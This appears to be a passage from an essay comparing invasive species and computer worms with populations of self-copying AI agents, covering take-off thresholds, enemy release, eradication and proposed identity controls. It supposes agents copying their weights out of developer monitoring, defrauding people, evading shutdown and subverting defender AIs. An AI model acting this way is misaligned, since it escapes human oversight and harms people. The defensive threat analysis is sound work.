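Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any existing group of agents is close to take-off. There is little evidence on how much cooperation helps. Crawley and Tanaka used OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in software. The results were compatible with the formula, with exponents between 0.025 and 0.069 rather than the 0.1 used above. With those exponents, the threshold in the illustration would be anywhere from about 360 to about 11 million agents. Even that range may be misleading, because each exponent comes from only three group sizes and the test does not involve setting up new agents.

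Companies already run much larger groups than this. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A test with few agents could miss the danger. In one of their examples, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds that the population would shrink, but the same agents would multiply if there were more than about 463 of them.

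Larger groups might also cooperate less well than the formula implies. Crawley and Tanaka tried a version in which a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel, limits the useful work a group can do. The threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 550, and if cooperation helps too little, no population can grow. In another version, coordination takes so much effort that adding agents eventually makes the group less effective, and only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

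The upper figure in that version is a stable equilibrium only if the agents cannot avoid congestion. Crawley and Tanaka note that leaving surplus agents idle or dividing them into independent groups would prevent the decline in useful work.

The main model has no upper equilibrium because *a* and *m* stay constant however large the population becomes. A constant *a* means that compute, stolen accounts and other resources never become scarce. Once a population passes the threshold, it keeps growing, and in the illustration its growth rate approaches 30% per round. The model therefore covers whether growth can start but cannot predict where it would end.

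Adding scarcity would change that. If *a* in the illustration fell in a straight line from 0.5 in an empty world to zero at 10,000 agents, the threshold would be about 60 and the population would level off at around 3,300. The population could still overshoot that level if scarcity took effect late. The equations leave out people, so they cannot show whether people would do well or badly at that level.

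A constant *m* is questionable too. A large population might attract more attention and lose a greater share of its members, which would slow its growth. If defenders had limited capacity, however, the share lost would fall as the population grew, and take-off would be easier than in the model.

### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI companies look for a threshold before they deploy large groups of agents. A company would run gradually larger populations in a controlled environment and measure how the agents' success at hacking or copying themselves out of the company's systems changed with group size. It would also estimate how many new agents the captured resources could support and how quickly people would shut down unauthorised ones. It could then estimate the threshold and keep its deployments below it. It would have to repeat the tests for each new generation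 of models, because more capable agents would need fewer partners.

They call the tests "ecological red teaming". Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. They call the gradual increase in numbers "population pacing".

The proposal would help to close the gap between tests with 16 agents and deployments of 10,000, but large tests are expensive. The threshold in the real world also depends on both what the agents can do and how quickly outsiders would detect them, and a controlled environment is better suited to measuring the agents' abilities than the speed of detection.

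Limiting the size of each deployment would not necessarily limit the size of the population, because separate groups could combine, including groups of freely available agents that no company controls. In the illustration, two isolated groups of 40 agents would each tend to shrink, but if they found each other and worked together, the group of 80 would tend to grow.

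## How introduced species drive residents out

Most introduced species that establish themselves have little known effect on resident species. A minority have wiped out residents, but seldom by outcompeting them.

### The global record

A 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, gives the broadest count. Biologists have recorded more than 37,000 introduced species that are established somewhere, and they add about 200 a year. More than 3,500 of these, or roughly one in ten, count as invasive, which in the assessment requires documented harm. The share ranges from 6% of established plants to 22% of established invertebrates. The true overall share is probably higher, because nobody has studied the effects of many of the others.

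According to IPBES, invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded animal and plant extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%. Such figures depend on the Red List, a database in which specialists record the threats to each species. *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (Smith 2020) used only groups in which the specialists had assessed every species, such as birds and mammals, because in other groups they often assess the most threatened species first. Invasive species contributed to 165 of the 291 extinctions in the groups it used (57%), hunting, logging and other harvesting to 46%, and farming to 22%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one extinction can have several causes.

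Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, report much lower shares. Of 981 extinctions, they attribute 9% to introduced species alone and 13% to introduced species together with other causes. Introduced species were a likely or possible contributor to another 13%. Much of the gap comes from extinctions with no known cause. In 2017 the Red List gave no cause for 461 of its 935 extinct species. Introduced species contributed to 300 of the extinctions, which is 32% of the whole list but 63% of those with a recorded cause.

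The recorded causes of extinctions are uncertain. Bacher, Galil and colleagues note in *Impacts of invasive alien species on nature, nature's contributions to people*, the chapter behind the IPBES figures, that specialists rely on published studies and expert opinion, and that good information is scarce for extinctions before the 1950s. The Red List mentions an introduced species in 327 extinctions but rates it as a significant cause in only 186. An introduced species may also eliminate a species that hunting or farming had already made rare.

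The 2017 data show a clearer difference between introduced and native species. Introduced species were the sole recorded cause of 126 extinctions, whereas native species contributed to only 28 and were never the sole cause. This is further evidence that the way species already living together affect each other is a poor guide to what happens when a new one arrives.

About 90% of the extinctions in which introduced species were a major cause happened on islands. Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but have had 75% of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Many island species live in one small place, so an introduced species that spreads across the island reaches their entire population.

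*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes an analysis of 912 extinctions by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens. Nearly two-thirds of the extinct species lived on islands, and Hawaii alone had almost a quarter of those island losses, according to Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025). Introduced species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands, but habitat loss was the main cause on continents, where most threatened species now live. Saban and Wiens therefore object to projecting the island record into the future. Humans resemble a mainland species more than an island one, because some eight billion of them are spread across the inhabited continents. But distance would protect them less against AI agents that could copy themselves to another continent in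 minutes.

### Predators, diseases and competitors

Competition accounts for 24% of the mechanisms by which IPBES found introduced species harming native ones, and predation for 18%. Predators are far more prominent in extinctions. Smith's counts for some of the worst invaders show this difference, though the same native species can appear in several rows.

| Newcomer | Main way it does harm | Extinct species | Threatened species |
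|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Predation | 95 | 740 |
| Cats | Predation | 73 | 433 |
| Rosy wolfsnail | Predation | 43 | 83 |
| Goats | Grazing | 25 | 352 |
| Chytrid fungus | Disease | 9 | 414 |
| Cinnamon tree | Competition | 6 | 203 |

Other evidence supports the importance of predators. Tim Blackburn and colleagues compared 220 oceanic islands and reported in *Science* in 2004 that birds were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more predatory mammal species had become established after European colonisation. In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues linked introduced mammalian predators to the extinction of 142 species of bird, mammal and reptile, or 58% of the recent extinctions in those groups.

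People took the predatory rosy wolfsnail to many Pacific islands from the 1950s to the 1970s to control another introduced species, the giant African land snail. The wolfsnail also ate the native tree snails. Peh and Bird report that it eliminated 51 species from a single family in less than ten years. Bacher and colleagues cite a re-evaluation that attributes at least 134 extinctions to it. That is three times the number in the table, because the Red List misses many extinct snails.

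The chytrid fungus infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, and people have spread it around the world by moving live animals. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, including 90 that were presumed extinct. Max Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that the evidence for many of these cases was missing or weak. Smith's figure of nine is much lower partly because it includes only species formally listed as extinct on the Red List by 2016. Although the number of extinctions is disputed, the fungus has clearly devastated many populations.

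Extinctions through competition alone are much harder to find. The ecologist Mark Davis pointed out in 2003 that introduced species made up nearly 20% of North America's wild plant species, yet there was little or no evidence that they had driven any native plant extinct. In 2008 Dov Sax and Steven Gaines found a similar pattern on islands. New Zealand had about 2,000 native plant species and about as many introduced ones growing wild, but only three native species had died out.

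Under the coexistence condition, a weaker competitor survives if its needs differ enough from the newcomer's. For example, it may grow in poorer soil or in a different season. But needing different food from a rat does not protect a bird if the rat eats its eggs.

Competitors can still drive a resident out of most of a country. Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s, and the native red squirrel has since vanished from most of England and Wales. Greys eat many of the same seeds as reds and digest acorns better. They also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but usually kills reds. Steven Rushton and colleagues found that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried the virus. In northern Italy, greys have replaced reds without the virus, so competition alone can displace a resident, though it takes longer.

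None of this appears in the global extinction figures, because red squirrels still live across much of Europe and northern Asia. Bacher and colleagues count 1,215 local extinctions caused by introduced species, including 187 caused by plants.

### Delayed extinctions

Competition can also take centuries to drive a plant species extinct, so plants may seem safer from it than they are. Suppose a newcomer causes a population of a million native plants to shrink by 2% a year. After 200 years about 17,600 would be left, and a botanist would still record the species as present. The last plant would die after nearly 700 years. Ecologists call future losses of this kind an "extinction debt". Long-lived trees and dormant seeds in the soil can delay extinction further, although Peh and Bird cite studies in which invading plants had also depleted the natives' seeds.

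In 2013 Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine studied native plants that survive in patches of Californian grassland where introduced European grasses grow badly. The grasses had shrunk these refuges and made it harder for seeds to travel between them, so plants that died out in one refuge were less likely to return. Gilbert and Levine calculated that plants that would eventually go extinct could take hundreds of years to do so.

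Nobody knows how many native plants are in this position. Over a decade of study, a decline that takes centuries looks much like coexistence, and Peh and Bird think the delays are impossible to estimate. The small number of extinctions is therefore good evidence that competition usually works slowly, but weaker evidence that residents survive it. A slow decline would give people time to respond if they recognised it.

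### Predators with another source of food

A predator that eats only one kind of prey should become scarce before it has eaten the last of them. Many of the worst invaders have other food, and a simple model shows why this matters. Let *B* be the number of birds on an island and *C* the number of introduced cats:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 0.2B\left(1-\frac{B}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) - 0.001BC$$

The first part is logistic growth. The birds increase by up to 20% a year when they are scarce, and level off at a million if there are no cats. In the second part, each cat kills 0.1% of the birds a year.

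Suppose first that the cats eat only these birds, and that each cat needs 400 a year for cat births to match cat deaths. A cat catches that many when the island has 400,000 birds. The populations settle at 400,000 birds and 120 cats, which together eat 48,000 birds a year, as many as the birds can replace. If a storm cuts the birds to 300,000, the cats go hungry and decline, and the birds recover.

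Now suppose that somebody releases rabbits, which feed the cats so well that the number of cats no longer depends on the birds. The outcome for the birds then depends on how many cats the rabbits support:

| Cats living on rabbits | Birds in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 |
| 150 | 250,000 |
| 190 | 50,000 |
| 200 or more | 0 |

With 300 cats, the birds lose 30% a year and can replace at most 20%, so they keep declining even when few are left. A million birds would be gone in about 125 years. The cats' numbers stay steady throughout, and losing the last bird makes almost no difference to their diet. The model leaves out some things that could save the birds, such as cats no longer hunting birds that have become hard to find, or some birds nesting on cliffs that cats cannot reach.

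The native parakeet of Macquarie Island, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, lived alongside introduced cats for roughly 60 years. Sealers released rabbits in 1879, and by 1891 the parakeet was gone. The biologist Rowland Taylor argued that the rabbits had fed a larger population of cats through the winter, when the island's seabirds were away.

Cats seldom depend on any one prey species. *A global synthesis and assessment of free-ranging domestic cat diet* lists 2,084 species that they eat, 347 of which are of conservation concern. Diseases can also have more than one host. The chytrid fungus persists in amphibians that tolerate it, and squirrelpox persists in grey squirrels, so neither disappears when its most vulnerable hosts become rare. Similarly, AI agents that defrauded some customers and earned money from others would still have enough income when their victims ran out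 of money.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The only other snake there was a small, blind burrower. Birds disappeared first from the south, and by the mid-1980s they were vanishing from the far north. Biologists suspected disease or pesticides until Julie Savidge showed in 1987 that the losses had followed the spread of the snake.

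In 2003, Gary Wiles and colleagues reviewed the bird counts and found that twelve species had probably stopped breeding on Guam's main island, and eight more had declined by at least 90% across all or part of it. Declines of that size took an average of about nine years along three roadside routes and less than two years in one forest. The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is now extinct. The Guam kingfisher survived only because zoos had taken some into captivity.

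The snakes survived the loss of the birds by eating small lizards and rats, including introduced species. Their density fell after its peak, but they remained common for decades. The forest also lost the birds that carried its seeds. Haldre Rogers and colleagues estimated in 2017 that this loss could have reduced new seedlings of two common trees by 61–92%.

### Residents without defences

Guam's birds had not evolved with a predator that climbed to their nests at night. Bacher and colleagues write that island birds that had never met rats or cats were particularly vulnerable for the same reason. On islands without mammals, many birds had lost the ability to fly or nested on the ground. In 2007, Pälvi Salo and colleagues combined experiments from around the world and found that introduced predators suppressed their prey about twice as much as native predators did.

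Resident species can sometimes adapt to an invader. Highly poisonous cane toads have been spreading through Australia since people released them there in 1935. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine found in 2006 that black snakes from areas with toads tolerated the poison better than snakes from elsewhere and refused to eat toads. The change took fewer than 23 generations, and it required some snakes to survive long enough to breed. Guam's flycatcher had no comparable chance because its losses came within a few years. People can develop a new defence and teach it to one another within a generation, but AI agents might also change their methods much faster than toads do.

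### Newcomers that remake the habitat

The mechanism IPBES records most often, at 27%, is a change to the environment, such as its soil or water. A newcomer can do this without eating the residents or competing for their food. In 1946 the Argentine government released 20 North American beavers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Their descendants have felled and flooded large areas of forest. Many North American trees can regrow from the stump or survive in wet ground, but the southern beeches of Tierra del Fuego mostly cannot.

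Habitat change can also help other introduced species. In Hawaii, introduced pigs contribute indirectly to the decline of native birds by rooting up the forest floor, which creates places where introduced mosquitoes can breed. The mosquitoes carry malaria and pox to the birds, according to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*.

The same introduced species may do much less harm elsewhere. IPBES gives the example of the sea walnut, a jellyfish-like animal. In the Black Sea, it depleted the plankton that anchovies eat and contributed to the anchovies' collapse. It has had no such effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

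### Newcomers that help one another

In 1999 Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed that some introduced species make it easier for others to invade, which they called "invasional meltdown". On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, introduced ants reduced the number of native red crabs, and the giant African land snail then multiplied.

*Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?* (Ricciardi, 2026) describes a longer chain of events in the Great Lakes. Introduced mussels clear the water by filtering it, so more light reaches the lake bed and algae grow thickly. When the algae rot, they use up the oxygen, so botulism bacteria multiply. The mussels take in the bacteria, an introduced fish called the round goby eats the mussels, and loons die after eating the gobies. The same mussels and gobies had lived together in European waters for decades with no recorded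 outbreak of this kind, so nobody could have predicted it from their history there.

Ricciardi considers two ways harm could grow as introduced species accumulate. Harm might grow in proportion to their number, with each species carrying a fixed risk. Data from 17 freshwater and marine ecosystems fit this idea, with about one introduced species in ten severely reducing or eliminating a native population. Harm might instead grow faster than their number because the species interact. Ten species form 45 possible pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of species roughly quadruples the opportunities for a harmful combination.

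The evidence for the second idea is mixed. The share of bird species lost from oceanic islands rises more than proportionally with the number of introduced predatory mammals. But a 2015 review found that introduced animals more often weakened one another's effects than strengthened them, and Ricciardi acknowledges that biologists have rarely documented meltdown transforming a whole ecosystem. Invasions are still accelerating in many large ecosystems, which counts against the older view that communities become harder to enter as they fill up, but the acceleration could also be due to people transporting more species.

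Ricciardi adds that an introduced species can seem harmless for a long time, then become harmful when another invader arrives. Similarly, AI agents that caused little trouble by themselves could become more dangerous if another kind of agent began selling them stolen accounts.

### The spread of people

*Homo sapiens* is also a newcomer almost everywhere outside Africa. By about 10,000 years ago, roughly two-thirds of the world's genera of land mammals heavier than 44 kilograms had disappeared, according to a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. Australia lost 88% of its genera, South America 83% and North America 72%, but Africa, where large mammals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, lost only 18%.

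Researchers have argued for decades about whether people or changes in climate were mainly responsible for the extinctions. Ground sloths provide some of the best evidence that people were at least partly responsible. They died out on the American mainland around 11,000 years ago, but David Steadman and colleagues found in 2005 that sloths on Caribbean islands survived about 6,000 years longer, until after people arrived there. A worldwide change in climate should have affected both groups at about the same time.

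However, archaeologists have found few sites in North America where people clearly killed animals that later went extinct, and most of those animals were mammoths or mastodons. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues compared estimates of human and large-mammal numbers in North America and found that the mammals' decline matched a fall in temperature better than a rise in the human population. In many places, dates are also too uncertain to establish whether people arrived before the decline began, and people and cooling may have caused it together.

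The evidence that people caused extinctions is much stronger in New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300. Nine species of moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries, and the climate did not change enough to explain it. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the settlers numbered no more than about 2,000 when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The settlers also ate seals, fish and plants, so a shortage of moa would not have starved them.

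People hunted unfamiliar animals with weapons, fire and cooperation, without having to evolve claws or venom. They could teach each other a better method within a season, while their prey could adapt only over generations. This makes human expansion a closer precedent than rats or snakes for AI agents that could improve their own methods and share them. The precedent is weaker in another respect, because people could study AI agents, warn each other and organise a response, which moa could not do when humans arrived.

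## Natural enemies and deliberate removal

Unlike the moa, people can organise against an invader. They have done so against rats, weeds and computer worms, sometimes with complete success. Newcomers also meet predators, parasites and diseases, which may keep their numbers well below what their resources could support. Either kind of check might keep a population of AI agents small even if compute were plentiful.

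### Enemy release

In its native range, a species has enemies that have had a long time to adapt to it. When people carry a few individuals elsewhere, most of those enemies stay behind. The founders may be healthy, or may travel as seeds or eggs that carry no infection. A parasite that needs two hosts dies out if one of them is missing, and some diseases disappear because the new population is at first too sparse to pass them on. Biologists call this "enemy release", and it may explain how a species that is unremarkable in its native range becomes a pest elsewhere.

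Two studies in *Nature* in 2003 measured how many parasites and diseases species leave behind when they spread to a new region. Charles Mitchell and Alison Power looked up the diseases recorded on 473 European plants that now grow wild in the United States, and Mark Torchin and colleagues did the same for the parasites of 26 animal species. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) summarise both. The animals had an average of 16 kinds of parasite in their native range. They brought only three with them and picked up about a quarter as many new kinds as they had lost, for a total of roughly six. The plants escaped more than 90% of their fungal and viral diseases and gained only 13% as many new ones. Viruses arrived with the plants more often than fungi did, perhaps because each virus can infect more kinds of plant.

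Losing enemies helps a newcomer only if those enemies were holding it back, so a plant that escapes twenty harmless fungi gains almost nothing. In *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, Brian and Catford (2023) propose that the benefit depends on how much harm the enemies do, how diverse they are, and how the host has adapted. Torchin and Mitchell describe an experiment in which researchers protected soapbush, a tropical shrub, from fungi and insects in Costa Rica, where it is native, and in Hawaii, where it is invasive. The protection helped only in shaded Costa Rican forest. Enemies therefore seem to keep the shrub out of forests at home, and their absence may explain why it invades forests in Hawaii. European beachgrass, however, gained no such advantage in California, although far fewer kinds of parasitic worm attack its roots there.

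In *How strong is enemy release?*, Zeng, Schembri and colleagues compiled 691 comparisons covering plants, animals and algae. On average, an introduced species faced only 30% as much pressure from enemies in its new range as at home, and 57% as much as closely related natives did. But in 36% of the comparisons, the introduced species faced more pressure, and they found no significant effect on how well introduced species survived and reproduced. Enemy release is common, but it explains less about invasions than the counts of missing parasites suggest.

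Introduced species also accumulate new enemies over time. *Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals* (Schatz and Park, 2025) reports that red deer have 104 recorded kinds of parasite in Europe and 31 in North America. Of the 31, 17 came from Europe and 14 are new to the deer. Across the five mammals in the study, the new parasites tended to be related to the ones the animals had lost. *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges* (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010) estimates that European plants that reached North America 400 years ago have six times as many diseases there as those that arrived 40 years ago.

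It is uncertain how long introduced species stay free of their natural enemies. *When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025) cites an analysis in which this enemy release lasted as little as 50 years. But fieldwork on 16 plant species for *The great escape* found 6.55 times as much leaf damage in the native range as in the new one, with no clear link to how long ago each species had arrived.

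The return of enemies can make matters worse for resident species. Dickie and colleagues modelled a native plant and an invader that do not compete but share an enemy. The native coexists with the enemy until the invader arrives. The invader grows fast enough to tolerate heavy losses, so it feeds a much larger population of the enemy, which eats most of the slower-growing native. Rabbits had the same effect on Macquarie Island by feeding the cats that hunted parakeets. Measures against AI agents could also harm people more than the agents. If banks responded to fraud by closing any suspicious account, an agent might open another within minutes, while a person wrongly locked out could miss a month's rent.

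An AI agent's closest equivalent to a home range is its developer's computer system, where software monitors it and staff can stop it. An agent that copied its weights to rented servers would no longer be subject to those checks, and a model that anyone can download never has them. People can devise new checks much faster than fungi evolve, but they would have little time if the number of agents doubled every month.

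### Resistance by residents

Charles Elton had denied that there was a balance of nature, but he thought some communities could keep newcomers out. He argued in 1958 that a community with many species leaves few resources unused and is more likely to contain a predator or parasite that can control an invader, as Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* explains.

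*Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined experiments on plants and found that resident competitors, a greater diversity of residents and resident plant-eaters all greatly reduced invaders' success. They mostly limited how abundant the invaders became and seldom kept them out completely. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006) combined 63 field experiments and found that native plant-eaters suppressed introduced plants, whereas introduced plant-eaters helped them. Plants seem to be most vulnerable to animals they did not evolve with, so introduced cattle or goats may help introduced weeds spread by eating the native plants that compete with them.

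Researchers can repeat an invasion many times with bacteria. In Jeff Gore's laboratory at MIT, Hu and colleagues assembled 17 communities, each from a different set of 20 species, and let them settle for six days. In eight of the communities, the species' numbers kept fluctuating. The team then added invaders, one species at a time, and checked six days later whether they had survived. The invaders survived in eight of 61 attempts on fluctuating communities but in only one of 60 on stable ones. The fluctuating communities had about twice as many surviving species, so this result is the opposite of Elton's prediction that communities with more species resist invasion better. Fluctuations may open temporary gaps that an invader can use.

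The difference rests on nine successful invasions. Levine told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such rapid fluctuations matter much in forests or grasslands, where many plants live for decades. They may matter more among short-lived insects or plankton. A market where software and prices change every week could be more like a plankton community than a forest.

Stronger competition among the bacteria made invasion less likely, but invaders that did get in changed the community more. A long record of repelling newcomers therefore doesn't mean that the first successful invasion will be mild. *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes* (Ye, Shalev and Ratzke, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which strong enough resistance from resident microbes completely stopped an advancing invader.

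Companies' own AI systems would provide this kind of resistance if they did the same work as independent agents at a lower price. Evidence from plants suggests that such competition is more likely to keep independent agents scarce than to keep them out.

### Biological control

People sometimes introduce the natural enemies that an invader lacks. In the 1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, covered about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. Scientists released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat it, and within about seven years most of the cactus was gone. Both species survive there at low numbers, an equilibrium that is benign at least for the farmers, who got their land back.

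Most attempts at biological control achieve much less. *Trends in the classical biological control of insect pests by insects* (Cock, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) counts 6,158 introductions of insects to control other insects up to 2010. About a third led to an established population, and 10% gave satisfactory control. The share of pest species controlled was higher, at 29% of 588, because people often tried several enemies against the same pest. The National Invasive Species Council's *Addressing the Needs of Classical Biological Control Programs* cites a success rate of 27% for programmes against invasive plants.

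*Classical biological control against insect pests* (Seehausen 2021) argues that the 10% figure is too low because it includes many poorly designed programmes. It also found that success became more likely as people introduced more natural enemies, especially against pests that breed only once a year.

An introduced enemy can also attack the wrong target, as the rosy wolfsnail did, or become less deadly over time, as the myxoma virus did after Australians released it against rabbits.

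### Eradication

Attempts to remove every member of an introduced vertebrate population from an island usually succeed. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) gathered the reported attempts, mostly by poisoning, trapping or shooting, in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*. Of 1,550 attempts on 998 islands over more than a century, 88% succeeded, according to American Bird Conservancy's *New Study Shows Eradicating Invasive Species from Islands Produces Global Impact*. People choose islands where they expect to succeed, and failures may go unreported, so the rate would be lower for an island picked at random.

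In 1995, Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien set out the main biological conditions for eradication. People must remove animals faster than the population can replace them, at every population size. They must also be able to reach every animal that could breed, detect the last few survivors, and prevent new arrivals. Missing even one condition can undo a campaign. If hunters killed 99% of a million animals whose numbers can double every month, the population could grow from 10,000 back to a million in less than seven months.

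Early detection makes removal easier. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn reported in 2002 that Californian officials had usually eradicated weed infestations smaller than a hectare, but only about a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000 hectares. In March 1999 divers found black-striped mussels in marinas in Darwin, Australia, where a survey about six months earlier had found none. The authorities shut the lock gates between the marinas and the sea, poured in chlorine and copper sulphate, and killed all the mussels within about a month, along with most other life in the water.

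AI agents would be unlikely to meet Bomford and O'Brien's conditions for eradication. Few parts of the internet can be sealed off, and a stored copy of the weights is easy to hide. Keeping numbers low would be more realistic, but people would have to keep removing copies.

### Code Red and Conficker

The closest precedent in software is the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. In June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its web-server software. About a month later the Code Red worm used that flaw to infect more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Each infected machine tried internet addresses at random and sent a copy of the worm to any vulnerable server it reached.

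Code Red stopped spreading that night because its author had written it to switch to attacking the White House website on the 20th of each month. It started again on 1 August, apparently from a few machines whose clocks were wrong. Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver estimated that it initially grew at only about 40% of its July rate, because many owners had installed the patch. David Moore and colleagues found that it took 16 days for most machines to get the patch, and that thousands still lacked it after six weeks. The worm kept returning at the start of each month.

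Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and infected millions of computers. Each day the infected machines used the date to generate a list of 250 web addresses, which they checked for new instructions. A group of security companies and researchers calculated the lists in advance and registered the addresses themselves. Within months, Conficker's creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders had to persuade the organisations that run more than a hundred top-level domains (the endings of web addresses) to block them.

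The defenders largely kept the worm's authors from using the infected machines, but were much less successful at cleaning them. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in 2015 that about a million machines were still infected, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference to the decline in infections. A fix existed before either worm began to spread, but both worms persisted for a long time.

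### The epidemic threshold

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, adapted the mathematics of disease to computer viruses. In the simplest version of their model, *i* is the share of machines that are infected. One infected machine would infect *β* others a day if all the others were clean, and owners clean a share *δ* of the infected machines each day:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1-i) - \delta i$$

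An infection can spread from low numbers only if the infection rate *β* is greater than the removal rate *δ*. Above this epidemic threshold, the infected share levels off at 1 − *δ*/*β*. If *β* is 0.5 per day, cleaning 10% of infected machines a day leaves 80% infected in the long run, cleaning 40% leaves 20%, and cleaning 60% eliminates the infection. Defenders can therefore eliminate an infection without finding every infected machine at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies can replace themselves.

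A cleaned machine can catch the virus again in this model, but a patched one cannot. If owners patch a share *v* of all machines, 1 − *i* becomes 1 − *v* − *i*, and the infection spreads only if *β*(1 − *v*) is greater than *δ*. With *β* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.1, the long-run results are:

| Machines patched | Machines infected |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 10% |
| 80% or more | 0 |

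Patching half the machines reduces the infection but does not end it. This may be part of the reason why worms linger.

The model also assumes that every machine is equally likely to infect every other. Kephart and White found that infections spread less easily when people exchange programs mostly within small groups. Highly connected machines make infections spread more easily. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that the threshold can almost disappear in a very large network where a few machines have an enormous number of connections. Patching machines at random then achieves little, and protecting the most connected ones first works better.

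If AI agents cooperate, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a removal rate that eliminates a small group may fail against a large one.

### What could check AI agents

Detecting agents and closing their accounts would raise the share that stop running each month. An agent that rents servers needs an account with a cloud company and a way to pay, and losing either could shut it down. Closing accounts works less well if the agent can open new ones quickly, or if it runs on hijacked machines whose owners have not noticed.

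Patching reduces the number of machines that agents can take over, but it doesn't stop agents that pay honestly for the machines they use. It would also protect less against agents than against worms such as Code Red. That worm depended on one flaw, so one patch could stop it, but an agent that can write software might look for another.

People can also shut down the machines an agent runs on, as they could have in the Hugging Face incident. Dean Ball expects future groups of agents to combine models from several developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies, which would make them very hard to dismantle. Shutting down such a group would take the kind of international cooperation that Conficker required.

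Other AI systems could search for rogue agents and repair the flaws those agents exploit, and unlike people, they could work as fast as their targets. But the record of biological control suggests that most such defenders would achieve less than hoped, and a badly designed one could cause damage itself. A rogue agent might also hack a defender or persuade it to change sides.

### Ball's artificial limits

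Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that most limits on self-sovereign agents "will have to be artificial", and he proposes several that institutions could enforce. He thinks such agents are inevitable. Some people, a few of them wealthy, have told him that they intend to release swarms of them.

Ball opposes a complete ban. He argues that agents unable to earn money legally would have more reason to turn to crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He proposes instead to give every agent a permanent, unique identifier, like a Social Security number. An agent acting for a person could be traced to that person, who could be held responsible for negligent or malicious use. If an agent with no owner committed crimes, the authorities could use its identifier to freeze its assets and blacklist it from the legal economy, while law-abiding agents could continue trading.

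People would need identifiers too, but Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech. A social media site could confirm that a user was human without learning the user's identity. Nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously, however. He would also bar ownerless agents from some actions in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

He also considers tying identifiers to a whole family of models, so that crimes by some agents could get every ownerless agent built on the same model blacklisted. He suggests that the AI systems that will soon do most of the research at AI companies would then have a reason to make their successors behave well. This would work only if those systems cared what happened to other agents, and it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

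Ball hopes that these incentives would lead to a kind of symbiosis. Trees produce oxygen as a by-product of staying alive, and agents might likewise do useful work cheaply because they need to pay for their own compute. He acknowledges that nature also contains predators and parasites, and thinks institutions will determine which strategies prevail among agents. This is more careful than expecting balance to arise by itself, because it depends on people building institutions that do not yet exist. He doubts that the United States could build them, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

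Patrick McKenzie received a complaint from a supposed agent that suggests identity checks may already have some effect. An agent could get around them by stealing an identity or paying someone to lend one. If a few cloud companies or countries ignored the blacklist, they would become refuges, like the parts of an island that poison does not reach.

### When the target adapts faster

A check that works today may fail if its target improves faster than the check does. Suppose a population of agents grows 10% a month from new copies but loses 15% a month to defenders, so it shrinks. If the agents increase their growth rate by 5% of its current level each month, gains will overtake losses after a little more than eight months. If defenders also increase the loss rate by 3% of its current level each month, this is delayed until about month 21. To prevent it, defenders would have to improve as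 fast as the agents.

Some animals have evolved resistance to the methods used to remove them. Rats in Scotland were resistant to the poison warfarin by 1958, less than ten years after Britain began using it. Laws and identification systems usually take years to change, while the developers of the computer worm Conficker needed only months to increase their list of addresses two-hundredfold.

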